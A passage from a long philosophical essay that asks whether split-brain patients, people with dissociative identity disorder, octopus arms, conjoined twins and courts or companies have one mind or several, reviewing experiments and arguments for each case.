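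People with undivided brains make up reasons too. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, and that none of them mentioned its position. But the position was no reason to prefer those stockings, whereas there was a good reason for P.S. to pick the shovel, and he couldn't give it. His choice made much more sense in light of what his right hemisphere had seen than in light of anything he could say. The smoker's walk to the shop was not an example of this kind of behaviour.

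Bennett and Hacker thought that attributing knowledge to a hemisphere added nothing to an account of the cut fibres. The cut explains why the snow scene had no influence on what P.S. said, but not why his left hand went to the shovel rather than another tool. To predict that, we have to suppose that something in him recognised snow, knew what shovels are for and was trying to do as the experimenters asked. Similar suppositions predict what other patients do. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, with no idea why. Michael Miller, a psychologist at UC Santa Barbara, says that a patient holding a comb in the left hand will run it through their hair if someone tells them just to use what they are holding. If we treated these actions as separate reflexes, we would need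 a new reflex for every object.

So during such tests the right hemisphere seems to be a sub-agent. It has an aim, information that the patient can't report, and enough control of a hand to use that information. It is harder to say whether it is a sub-mind, because a sub-mind needs a broad body of attitudes of its own. The right hemisphere certainly has access to such a body. Sperry and his colleagues found that patients identified people and objects, and reacted to them emotionally, about as well through the right hemisphere as through the left. But the hemispheres share a past, and the left believes nearly everything the right believes about snow and shovels. The experiments mostly separate what each has seen in the last few seconds. One could therefore describe P.S. as a person with a single set of beliefs, apart from a few recent ones that only one hemisphere has.

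A defender of two minds can reply that two copies of an encyclopaedia are two books even if every word is the same, because correcting one doesn't change the other. In these experiments, information that reaches one hemisphere often fails to reach the other, although nobody has shown how much their older beliefs come to differ over the years.

Joe also played a guessing game. The experimenters flashed a digit on his left, and he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down for higher or lower, until he said the right number. Although this looks like a game for two players, de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble finding the word for it. In that case, the game only helped him find the word.

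### Years of getting along

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients drive, hold down jobs and report feeling unchanged. Bogen remarked on their "social ordinariness". According to Schechter, after the first weeks or months, the only striking complaint many of them make is about the left hand. It may unbutton a shirt the patient is trying to button, or take things from a supermarket shelf that she doesn't intend to buy.

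Attributing separate aims to the hemispheres might explain what happened in the supermarket, but it doesn't explain their years of smooth cooperation. We would expect a second person who had lost the ability to speak to protest. Defenders of two minds answer that the hemispheres rarely have anything to disagree about, because they share a body and both see whatever is in front of the patient as soon as she moves her eyes.

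Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, doubts that two hemispheres would form the same plans just because they shared the same experiences. If they had different styles of thinking, they could see the same street but notice different things in it. He also rejects the idea that patients have two streams of consciousness only during experiments, since the brain's structure doesn't seem to change when an experiment begins.

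Even in experiments, the hemispheres don't separate as neatly as the famous cases suggest. Bayne describes a patient, N.G., who could match a pattern she felt with her left hand to one she saw on the right, but couldn't match one she felt with her right hand to one she saw on the left. She could also compare some things across the two halves of her visual field but couldn't name what was on the left, while another patient, L.B., could name things on the left but couldn't compare them with things on the right. If the operation had left two completely isolated minds, we would expect neither patient to manage either task.

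Nearly all tested patients can combine some kinds of information from both sides of their visual field. De Haan and colleagues report that patients shown a tilted line on each side can tell whether the two lines would join up if extended. If one dot appears on the left and another on the right a moment later, patients can tell whether it looks like a single dot moving. They can also say whether a flash appeared anywhere in view, and roughly where. Some patients who told earlier experimenters they saw nothing on the left may have meant they saw something they couldn't identify.

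### Answers from the wrong side

The Dutch psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged the textbook account in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), which reports extensive tests on two patients. Scans confirmed that surgeons had completely cut each patient's callosum. Like earlier patients, the two couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But when shown a single picture anywhere in view, they knew it was there and did well above chance at reporting its location, its orientation and what it was. They could do so in speech or with either hand, and the result held when Pinto's team looked only at the answers the patients felt sure of.

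According to the British Psychological Society's account of the research, the patients' accuracy depended on where the picture was, but they could answer by any means. One patient was much better at matching pictures to each other when they appeared on the left and at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right, whether answering aloud or by hand. Pinto's team concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves one conscious perceiver. De Haan and colleagues compare this perceiver's experience to watching a film with the sound out of sync.

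If these results hold for most patients, they remove the main evidence for two minds, which was that patients could respond to things shown on the left only with the left hand. But they also make the single mind look very odd, because someone who sees a circle on the left and a square on the right at the same moment ought to be able to say that they are different. Bayne makes a similar point about a patient who sees "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. If she experiences both words together, it seems she must experience them as a pair, but nothing she says or does shows that she does.

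*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018), a reply to Pinto co-written by Gazzaniga, describes three ways in which two separate minds could produce Pinto's results. One is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere moves part of the body and the other detects the movement. Schechter gives the example of a patient who has seen the word "cat" on the left. If the experimenter isn't careful, the patient may use his left hand to trace the letters on the back of his right hand, where his left hemisphere can feel them. Other cues may be tiny movements of the eyes or face that nobody in the room can see.

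The best example is L.B. again. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard flashed him numbers from 2 to 9 on the left, one at a time, and he named each correctly, but he took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one "stood out". When there were only two possible numbers, he and another patient took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name one on the left than one on the right. Gazzaniga and Hillyard couldn't tell whether a slight muscle movement or a signal inside the brain stopped the count.

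The second way would be a signal inside the brain. Connections below the cortex, in the midbrain, seem able to carry crude information about where something is. The third is that each hemisphere has some control of the arm on its own side, so the right hemisphere may sometimes point with the right hand. This can make the hemispheres look as if they have shared an idea. When a patient called J.W. saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. He never drew a sausage in a bun, and Volz and colleagues conclude that each hemisphere had taken a turn with the same hand.

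Pinto's team answered that patients had pointed to pictures on the wrong side about as fast as to pictures on the correct side, which leaves little time for cueing. Volz and colleagues replied that the patients had had years to practise, and according to Discover, both had their operations decades earlier. This is plausible, but if cues can be too small to see and nearly as fast as nerve fibres, it is hard to say what evidence would count against cueing. Recording the patients' eyes and muscles would help, as Volz and colleagues suggest. So would using pictures of any kind of object, since an arbitrary object is harder to signal than a number up to 7.

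The two sides also describe the results differently. According to Volz and colleagues, information about a picture's location crossed between the hemispheres in the crucial comparison, but information about its identity did not, as expected from cueing. Pinto's team reports above-chance recognition of both location and identity, regardless of how the patient answered.

Volz and colleagues draw their positive evidence for two streams of consciousness from tasks in which patients do better than other people. Patients searched a crowded display for a target about twice as fast when the display was split between the two sides as when it was all on one side. They could also remember two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which people with an intact callosum could not. This is good evidence that each hemisphere does its own searching and remembering. But de Haan and colleagues point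 out that many unconscious processes run side by side in everyone. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Visual integration across fixation* that the operation splits automatic processes and leaves conscious ones unified.

### One centimetre of bridge

Tests of newer patients have revived the older view. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three people with a completely cut callosum (NR, TJ and LJ) with BT, whose surgeons had left about a centimetre intact at the back for technical reasons. In one test, the experimenter touched one of the patient's fingers, and the patient indicated which one, using either the same hand or the corresponding finger of the other hand. In another, patients named objects that they held without seeing them. The table shows the number of correct answers out of total attempts.

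| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a touch with the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Locate a touch with the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

TJ tried to name only one object with her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing there. Yet she had correctly located every touch on that hand when she answered with the same hand. She also struggled to arrange coloured blocks with her right hand, and after a while she said something was wrong with her vision. She then made most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. Like P.S., she gave a sensible explanation that took no account of what her right hemisphere could do.

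BT showed no sign of a divided brain on any task, though Bekir and colleagues had expected him to do well only on visual ones, because anatomists associate the back of the callosum with vision. A companion study of the same group by Tyler Santander and others, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found the same result in brain scans. All four patients still had their deeper connections, but only BT's hemispheres worked together, so Bekir and colleagues doubt that those connections alone are enough. Computer simulations in an abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) suggest the same.

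However, the patients had had different amounts of time to recover, which complicates the comparison. When the researchers first saw them, BT had had almost six years, TJ 34 months, LJ 26 months and NR only six months. Pinto's patients had had decades. Recovery time may therefore explain part of the difference between BT and the others, and part of the disagreement with Pinto. The numbers are also very small. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues class as no better than guessing, while BT named four, which they class as a success. NR could also arrange the blocks with either hand.

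BT's case still matters to anyone who wants to count minds by the connections between them. If his results are typical, most of the callosum can be lost without causing a lasting division that simple tests can detect. Bekir and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold below which the remaining fibres can no longer compensate for the lost ones.

### Two thinkers, or a mind that changes sides

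The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in "Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness" (1971) that no whole number of minds fits these patients. The right hemisphere's behavior is too intelligent to be automatic, so the patient's mind can't be in the left hemisphere alone. But the patients are too well coordinated in daily life to be two people. And a single mind should be able to compare what it sees on the left with what it sees on the right, which the patients couldn't do in experiments. Nagel thought that the idea of a single person might one day seem quaint even for people with intact brains.

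His argument is weaker if cross-cueing and a shared body can explain why patients coordinate so well, because then their everyday behavior is no evidence against two minds. It would be stronger if better experiments still gave mixed results, with the same patient making some decisions once and others twice, and if no measure clearly deserved priority.

Bayne argues that a split-brain patient has one unified consciousness at every moment, and that it switches between the hemispheres. On this view, the left hemisphere of Sperry's patient was conscious when he spoke, and the right when he drew the dollar sign. Bayne rejects the view that patients have two streams of consciousness. He also rejects a partly unified stream, in which a patient would experience the left-hand word and the right-hand word each with the same mood, but not with each other, which he finds hard even to conceive of.

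An experiment by Jerre Levy, Colwyn Trevarthen and Sperry fits Bayne's view well. They showed patients composite faces, with half of one person's face on the left and half of another's on the right. Patients who had to name the face mostly went by the right half, and patients who had to pick it out from a set of pictures mostly went by the left, whichever hand they used. The task seems to have determined which hemisphere controlled the response. The patients who remembered two sequences at once are harder for Bayne to explain. He would have to say that one of the sequences got into memory without the patient being conscious of it.

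If consciousness switched between the hemispheres, a split-brain patient would have one stream of consciousness but could still have two sets of beliefs. People keep their beliefs while asleep, and the right hemisphere could likewise keep its own while consciousness was in the left.

Schechter thinks a split-brain patient has two thinkers but is only one person. She argues that the hemispheres affect each other mainly as two people do, with one perceiving what the other does. On this view, cross-cueing is evidence for two minds rather than against them, since a single mind wouldn't need to write "cat" on its own hand. People with intact brains also cue themselves, as when they hum a tune to remember a name, but the humming only helps them recall a name they already know, while the writing tells the left hemisphere something it never knew. Her view also depends on how much information passes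 directly between the hemispheres through the deeper connections, because the more they carry, the less the hemispheres are like two people.

She counts one person because neither thinker regards itself as distinct from the other. When either thinks "I", it means the whole human being. They therefore can't make each other promises or hold each other responsible, and other people treat them as one person. She can consistently count two minds because a mind needn't be a person.

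De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto, Bayne and Schechter, agree that the evidence doesn't yet show whether there is one conscious agent or two. They propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and imagine the activity assigned to her choice, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. Two agents who chose independently and had no favourites would agree about one time in four, and their chance of agreeing ten times in a row would be (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Steady agreement would therefore suggest a single decision, provided the options were dull enough that the hemispheres didn't share a favourite. Unrelated choices would support Schechter's view, while signs of choosing in only one hemisphere at a time would support Bayne's.

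Her claim about persons needs a different test. Both hemispheres recognise a photograph of the patient as a picture of herself, as Schechter would expect. One of the first patients briefly spoke of herself in the third person after her operation. It would be hard to maintain that a patient was only one person if, consistently for months, her left hand picked out her own photograph as "me" but pointed to a card labelled "somebody else" whenever an experimenter asked who had just been talking.

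## What do dissociative identities, octopus arms and joined twins show?

Some people who have never had split-brain surgery do say that someone else was talking a minute ago. Psychiatrists diagnose dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, in people who have two or more distinct identities and memory gaps too large to be ordinary forgetting. A patient might be Ruth at work and, in the evening, Tess, who is nine and afraid of men. Ruth may say that she knows nothing of what Tess did. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025) cites an estimate that 1.5 per cent of American adults have the disorder in any given year.

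In a split-brain patient, information fails to cross between the hemispheres, but according to Schechter, both have the same idea of who they are. Ruth and Tess would be the reverse case if they shared their information and differed only in who they thought they were.

### Does Ruth know what Tess knows?

Asking Ruth what she remembers can't settle this, because she may be unwilling to say or may not have tried to remember. In *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012) therefore measured quick responses, which are harder to control. Each patient chose two of her identities, one that was aware of a traumatic past and one that reported no memory of it. Both identities answered questions about things like their favourite food, best friends and primary school. Two weeks later the patient, in her amnesic identity,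 learned three new words and then saw a series of words on a screen. For each word, she had 800 milliseconds to press "yes" if it was one of the three she had learned or "no" if it wasn't.

The words that called for a "no" included some of that identity's own answers, some of the other identity's, and some unrelated to her. People are usually slower to press "no" when a word means something to them. So if Ruth doesn't know that Tess loves the circus, "circus" should take her no longer to reject than "harbour".

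Huntjens and her colleagues analysed the results of nine patients, 27 healthy women and 23 amateur actresses. The actresses had practised two invented identities for a week and been told to hide that one recognised the other's answers. The healthy women had only one identity, so for them the "other identity's answers" were just more irrelevant words. The table shows the average response times in milliseconds.

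| Group | Irrelevant words | Other identity's answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 462 | 487 | 491 |
| Actresses | 471 | 497 | 525 |
| Healthy women | 449 | 452 | 480 |

The patients were about 26 milliseconds slower to respond to the other identity's answers than to irrelevant words, a difference that would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. Yet a week earlier they had rated those answers as hardly more relevant to them than the irrelevant words. Huntjens and colleagues concluded that the information had passed between identities without the patients realising it.

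The study had only nine patients, though, and the check on its method was inconclusive. Patients should have been clearly slower to respond to their own answers than to irrelevant words, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The actresses couldn't hide their recognition either, so the test doesn't show whether a patient sincerely believes she has forgotten. It also covered details such as favourite foods, not memories of abuse.

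Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, found that only some information passes from one identity to another. In 12 patients with dissociative identity disorder, one identity heard a story about feeding ducks in a park and another heard one about looking at clothes online. About 45 minutes later, the first identity tried to recognise sentences from both. It recognised 67 per cent of the sentences from its own story and 35 per cent from the other. For the other story, the figure was 1 per cent among actors feigning amnesia, 2 per cent among people who had never heard it, and 88 per cent among people who had heard both stories and weren't feigning amnesia. In a second experiment, which tested memory for tasks the participants had carried out, patients recognised 38 per cent of what the other identity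 had done, and actors 3 per cent.

The patients therefore didn't behave like people pretending to have forgotten, or at least not like these actors. But the patients' scores on the other story varied widely. In a 2026 *Correction*, Marsh and colleagues doubled their figure for the standard deviation, to 36 percentage points. Some patients probably recognised almost none of the story and others most of it.

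Marsh and colleagues favour an explanation Huntjens had proposed, that patients have trouble remembering because of what they believe about their memories. If Ruth thinks the memory of the ducks is Tess's, she won't search for it, and if it comes to mind anyway, she may not accept it as hers. This fits with patients doing worst when they had to search. When asked to recall the stories without help, they recalled 8 per cent of the other identity's story, but they also recalled only 20 per cent of their own.

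An older experiment fits as well. In *Directed forgetting between, but not within, dissociative personality states* (2003), Elzinga, Phaf, Ardon and van Dyck gave 12 patients words to remember and words to forget, then had them switch identity. The patients recalled fewer words overall, especially those they had been told to forget, but indirect tests showed no memory loss. If each identity had its own store of memories, the instruction should have made no difference.

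### One patient with two names

Clinicians disagree about where the identities come from. On the trauma model, a child survives severe abuse by keeping the experience apart from the rest of her life. One version divides the personality into emotional parts, which hold the memories, and apparently normal parts, which go to work and look after the children. On the sociocognitive model, people learn from films, books and therapists to attribute their troubles to several identities. *Fact or Factitious?*, a study of real and simulated identities, quotes the psychologist Nicholas Spanos, who reduced the role to a few rules: behave as if several people live in your body, act as if the current one doesn't know about the others, and switch to another when the therapist gives the signal.

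Bachrach and Huntjens stress that accepting the sociocognitive model doesn't mean denying that patients suffer, even though Spanos's rules make them sound like frauds. People can learn and follow rules without knowing it, as children do with grammar. The two camps have also moved closer together. Both now accept that several causes may contribute, and proponents of newer versions of the sociocognitive model accept that many patients were abused as children, though not that abuse directly causes the disorder.

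The origin of the identities doesn't settle whether they are minds. A therapist could in principle create a second mind by accident, and abuse could produce violent mood swings in a single mind. The memory experiments matter more because they count against any version of either model in which each identity has memories the others can't reach.

Even so, two minds can share information and still want different things, like a married couple who read all of each other's letters. Suppose Tess hides the car keys in the piano so that Ruth can't visit their father. If Tess is a sub-agent with a secret, Ruth should search the house in earnest and press "no" as quickly for "piano" as for "harbour". The experiments suggest that she would be slower for "piano". Her search would then be less like a stranger's and more like the way Peter, the restaurant owner, avoided his envelopes.

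Ruth and Tess may still really differ in who they take themselves to be, though the evidence is mostly what patients say. According to Bachrach and Huntjens, patients report an unclear sense of self, but indirect tests find nothing unusual in how their ideas about themselves fit together. *Identity state-dependent self-relevance and emotional intensity ratings of words* cites research suggesting that patients don't always have a consistent sense of self over time, even in the same kind of identity. But patients' reports deserve more weight here than they do with memory, because Ruth can more easily be wrong about what she would recognise than about whether she thinks of herself as Ruth.

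So information seems able to pass between identities while their self-conceptions stay separate, which would mean there is one mind with several pictures of itself. The schema mode model, described by Bachrach and Huntjens, requires no more than this. In this model, everyone has modes, which are temporary ways of feeling, thinking and acting, such as that of a frightened child or a harsh critic. People with dissociative identity disorder switch between theirs more abruptly. We can predict that a patient will avoid men about as well from knowing that she is in a frightened mode as from knowing that she is Tess, and describing her in terms of modes doesn't suggest that Tess is making plans while Ruth is at work.

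Therapists have begun to treat patients on this basis. In one trial, six of eight patients no longer met the criteria for the disorder at follow-up. This is weak evidence that the therapy works, because the trial had no comparison group and Huntjens herself led it. Even if the therapy does work, the theory behind it could still be wrong.

### Parts that answer when somebody calls them

Many people with no such diagnosis also learn in therapy to talk as several parts. In Internal Family Systems, which the family therapist Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, a client questions her own parts and lets them reply. Parts called exiles carry painful feelings. Managers keep those feelings out of her awareness, for example by making her work late. Firefighters dull the pain when she feels it anyway, perhaps with drink.

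The method could produce the parts that practitioners think they find. A therapist who asks what the part that drinks is afraid of has already assumed that the part exists, is afraid and can answer. If the parts were there beforehand, therapists from different schools should find the same ones in the same client, and the parts' aims should predict what she does between sessions. If a Freudian finds an id and an Internal Family Systems therapist finds a firefighter, the therapists are probably supplying the parts themselves.

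One blogger had at times thought of people as groups of sub-agents, but gave up the idea because sub-agents seemed to require brain processes beyond those that appear to exist. The blogger now describes a single mind whose preferences sometimes work together and sometimes conflict. On this account, speaking as a part is like playing a role, and it lets someone express a few preferences that the others usually drown out. The parts are then like the epicycles of early astronomers, which predicted where the planets would be without describing how they move. A reader wondered whether the parts exist before anyone calls on them.

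The blogger also never felt much like several agents, but that is no better evidence than a client's feeling that she is several. The mask is a stronger reason, because it explains how a client can learn from talking with her firefighter that she drinks when she feels ashamed, although nobody was there but her. The therapy may also leave her with a lasting habit. After two years of speaking as her manager every Thursday, she may slip into that tone whenever a deadline approaches. This habit would still be a mode of hers and not a sub-agent, unless it used information or pursued plans that she couldn't.

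### The arm that reaches by itself

The anatomy of octopus arms suggests that they are separate, although the arms can't report this. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. When it reaches for something, a bend travels along the arm towards the tip. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues stimulated the nerve cord of amputated arms with short bursts of electricity, and the arms extended in the same way, according to *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* reports that severed arms also probe, grip with their suckers and recoil from unpleasant things.

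To make an arm reach, the octopus's brain therefore needs to set only the direction of the arm's base (two values), the progress of the bend (one value), and possibly how far the arm lengthens. The brain also seems to have no map of the body. Researchers who stimulated its highest motor centres saw several arms make the same movement, and could never get one particular arm to move alone.

The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante describes these findings in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022) and takes seriously the possibility that, if octopuses are conscious, there is also something it is like to be an octopus arm. In *Other Minds* (2016), Peter Godfrey-Smith compares the octopus's brain to a conductor and its arms to jazz musicians, who take some direction but improvise the rest.

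Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed in 2011 that the brain can do this job for a single arm. They built a transparent maze that an octopus could enter with only one arm. A visible mark showed which of three compartments to choose, and the arm had to leave the water on the way, so it couldn't follow the taste of the food. Six of seven octopuses learned to steer an arm to the right compartment. An arm can't see a mark at the far end of a maze, so the octopus must have guided it by sight. In 2020 Gutnick and her colleagues reported that octopuses could also learn to choose the correct branch of an opaque maze from what the arm felt, which suggests that the brain can use information from the arm as well.

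It isn't obvious how a brain with no map of the body does this. Perhaps it sends out a general order, and only the arm already in the maze can carry it out.

An arm meets two of the conditions for a sub-agent better than Tess does, because it has its own information about what its suckers are touching and can control movement without the brain. But we don't need beliefs to explain the severed arm's behaviour. It recoils when something harmful touches it, and adding that it believes it is in danger predicts nothing further. *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* describes recordings from a detached arm in which researchers could predict its movement with 58 per cent accuracy just from where they had stimulated it. That leaves a lot unexplained, but a reflex can vary without involving a belief. Vertebrates have circuits in the spinal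 cord that make them step and pull back from injury with little help from the brain, and hardly anyone thinks a spinal cord has beliefs.

Different behaviour could justify attributing beliefs and desires to a severed octopus arm. Suppose the arm learned that there was crab meat under rough tiles but not under smooth ones, and then lifted rough tiles, waited beside one that was stuck, and crossed a surface it normally avoided to reach another. One belief and one desire would explain all of that more simply than a list of reflexes. Carls-Diamante's question about experience would remain open either way. An arm might feel a pinch without believing anything, and knowing about the feeling wouldn't help us predict its movements any better than knowing about the reflex.

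### Two girls and one headache

Tatiana and Krista Hogan, Canadian twins born in October 2006, are joined at the head. The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* (2011) reports that brain images show what looks like a thin line running from one twin's brain to the other's. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, called it a thalamic bridge. It connects each girl's thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes on signals from every sense except smell, to her sister's.

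Most information about the twins comes from journalists and film-makers. The philosopher Tom Cochrane noted in *A case of shared consciousness* (2020) that no scientist had yet published a thorough first-hand report, and that documentaries tend to pick the most entertaining moments. Tatiana can reportedly say what is in front of Krista's eyes when her own are covered, and Krista can do the same for one of Tatiana's eyes. Each can tell when and where someone touches the other. One documentary also reported that, according to a brain scan, each twin's brain handles signals for three of her own limbs and one of her sister's, but it didn't say whether these signals were for feeling or movement.

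Other claims rest on what the family says. The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self* reports that a pacifier in one girl's mouth stopped the other from crying when the twins were babies. Their mother says she has never seen one happy without the other. The twins say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests an easy test, in which the twins silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment. Several successes in a row would rule out luck, and small movements would be a very awkward way to send the number.

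There seem to be two minds, whatever passes across the bridge. The girls fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. Tatiana likes ketchup, but Krista, who can taste what her sister eats, dislikes it and tries to stop her. This is easy to explain if Krista has a dislike that Tatiana lacks. It would be strange for a single person to enjoy the ketchup while struggling to keep it out of her own mouth. Attributing separate attitudes explains more here than it did for Ruth and Tess, because the twins' attitudes conflict at the same moment and each girl acts on her own.

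Their case shows that two minds can share information and even limbs. It also raises the question of whether, when both girls have a headache, there are two similar pains or one pain that both of them feel. Cochrane thinks there is probably only one. He compares a shared experience to a note that belongs to two chords. If one person hears a D with an F sharp and another hears the same D with an F natural, what they hear differs as a whole but has one part in common.

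He doesn't think that anything the twins say or do could prove this, since two perfectly matching pains would lead to the same reports. His argument is about where in the brain experiences occur:

1. The brain has no single place where everything comes together and becomes conscious.
2. Each aspect of an experience therefore occurs where the brain processes that aspect, and the brain doesn't generally copy it elsewhere.
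3. The brain processes important aspects of pain in or before the thalamus.
4. When something hurts Krista's arm, Tatiana can feel it only by drawing on that processing in Krista's brain.

If all this is right, the aspects of the pain that arise at this early stage belong to both girls. Aspects that arise later, such as working out where it hurts or what to do about it, may still differ between them. This could explain why, after Tatiana fell off a sledge and landed on her buttock, Krista said that she had felt it but that it hadn't hurt.

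Many scientists would object that processing in the thalamus isn't conscious until it interacts with wider networks, and each twin has her own wider networks. Cochrane replies that what makes a pain conscious may lie outside the thalamus without the pain itself being there, just as someone can turn on a lamp from across the room. This reply works only if a pain's character is distinct from someone's awareness of it. A person who thinks a pain simply is a certain kind of awareness will count two pains, because both girls are aware.

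The second premise is also doubtful. Cochrane defends it partly by arguing that evolution tends to reuse old machinery and that copying would be wasteful. But the visual cortex contains many maps of the same visual field, so evolution evidently doesn't eliminate all repetition. He could reply that each map adds something new, such as colour or motion, but then he would have to show that Tatiana's brain adds nothing to Krista's pain except its location and what to do about it. His conclusion is a reasonable guess about pain but has less support for sight, where most of the processing comes after the thalamus.

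Whether Krista has her own copy of the taste or shares Tatiana's makes little difference to explaining what the twins do. Either way, she pushes the ketchup away because she tastes it and dislikes it. The bridge also doesn't make either girl a part of the other. A composite mind here would have to be a third mind that belongs to the pair, and nothing they do seems to require one. They walk together smoothly, but two girls who have never been apart and can feel each other's legs would have learned to do that without one.

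## When the parts are people, does the whole have beliefs of its own?

Nobody doubts that the members of a court or a company have minds, so the question is whether the group has one too. Two sisters can walk together without a third mind to manage it. The case for a further mind seems stronger when people decide things together by a rule, because the rule can commit them to something that most of them think is false. In 2010 Justice John Paul Stevens wrote, in a dissent from a United States Supreme Court decision, that corporations have no beliefs, thoughts or desires. Yet American lawyers regularly discuss the opinions of the Court, which is itself a group.

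### Three judges and a contract

Suppose a court has to decide whether a defendant must pay for breaking a contract. By law he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and he did something that breached it (*q*). The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager imagined three judges who disagree in the following way.

| | Valid contract (*p*)? | Breach (*q*)? | Liable (*p* and *q*)? |
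|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it will hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he isn't liable. Only Judge 3 belongs to both the majority that finds a contract and the majority that finds a breach. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

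The dilemma needn't be rare. If each judge answered each of the first two questions by tossing a fair coin, 6 of the 64 possible results would produce it, or about 9 per cent. With very many judges, the figure would approach 25 per cent. Real judges hear the same evidence, so they tend to agree more often than they would by chance, which presumably makes the dilemma less common.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble doesn't come only from majority voting. They consider two or more people who judge a set of statements that includes *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the denial of "*p* and *q*". Each person's judgments are complete, which means that she accepts either each statement or its denial. They are also consistent, and she accepts every statement in the set that follows from the others she accepts. List and Pettit ask whether any rule can turn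 such judgments into collective judgments that are just as rational, while meeting three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and depends on it in the same way for every statement.

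No rule can, and for three judges the table is enough to prove it. Given anonymity and systematicity, the court's verdict on a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. One judge accepts "*p* and *q*" and two accept its denial. The court has to accept exactly one of these, so either two votes are enough and one isn't, or one vote is enough and two aren't. If two are enough, the court accepts *p* and accepts *q* but rejects "*p* and *q*". If one vote is enough and two aren't, it accepts "*p* and *q*" but rejects *p*, which is just as irrational.

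### A conclusion that nobody holds

A group that wants to be rational therefore has to give something up. It could give up anonymity by letting one member decide everything, but then its judgments are just hers. It could also hope that its members only ever disagree in an orderly way. Suppose five judges can sit in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The judge in the middle will always be in the majority, so the court's judgments will be the same as hers. In both cases, one member holds the same set of views as the group.

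The remaining option is to give up systematicity. The court can vote only on *p* and *q* and accept whatever follows. It then finds the defendant liable although two of its three judges think he isn't. List and Pettit describe a starker case. Three employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and they can bear the loss of pay. Each doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three think they should keep the pay rise. But each condition gets two votes out of three, so if they reason from those votes they will buy the guard.

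The judges' views about *p* and *q*, together with the procedure, fully determine the court's view about liability, but the judges' own views about liability do not. Suppose Judge 1 had thought that there was no contract either. He would still have answered no about liability, so the judges' answers in the last column of the table would stay the same. But *p* would now have only one supporter, and the court would find for the defendant.

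So the court has a belief of its own in the sense that most of its members don't share it. This doesn't show that it believes something in the way a judge does, because a single verdict involves very few of the tendencies that Schwitzgebel associates with believing. The political party in List and Pettit's other example shows more of them. In January a majority of its members votes to promise lower taxes, and in June a majority votes to promise more spending on defence. In September the party has to decide whether to cut other spending, and it can't sensibly ignore the earlier votes when it does. It may have to accept the cuts or go back on one of its promises. A party that takes account of its earlier decisions for years, and defends its conclusions when journalists question them, behaves quite like someone who reasons from what she already believes.

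The party's ability to go back on a promise also matters. When a person's beliefs conflict, she may give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. A group whose procedure always makes it accept the conclusion reasons in only one direction, and its verdicts depend heavily on who chose which questions to treat as premises.

### What the court's belief adds

If a court's procedure and its judges' attitudes explain everything it does, one might think that the court's own belief explains nothing. *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (Rupert, 2019) describes an appeal court whose members all vote to uphold a conviction, although none of them believes that the accused is guilty. One may feel bound by precedent, and another may fear a riot if the accused goes free. Once we know these reasons, we know why the court upheld the conviction, and adding that the court believed the accused guilty would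 explain nothing more.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig reaches a similar conclusion by asking what sentences about groups mean. When four people lift a piano, each contributes to a single event, the piano's going up. None of them lifts it alone, and the group is not a fifth lifter. *From Individual to Plural Agency* (Ludwig 2016) uses this idea to explain collective action without group agents. His second volume, *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, extends the approach to mobs, corporations and nation states, according to Michael Bratman's review.

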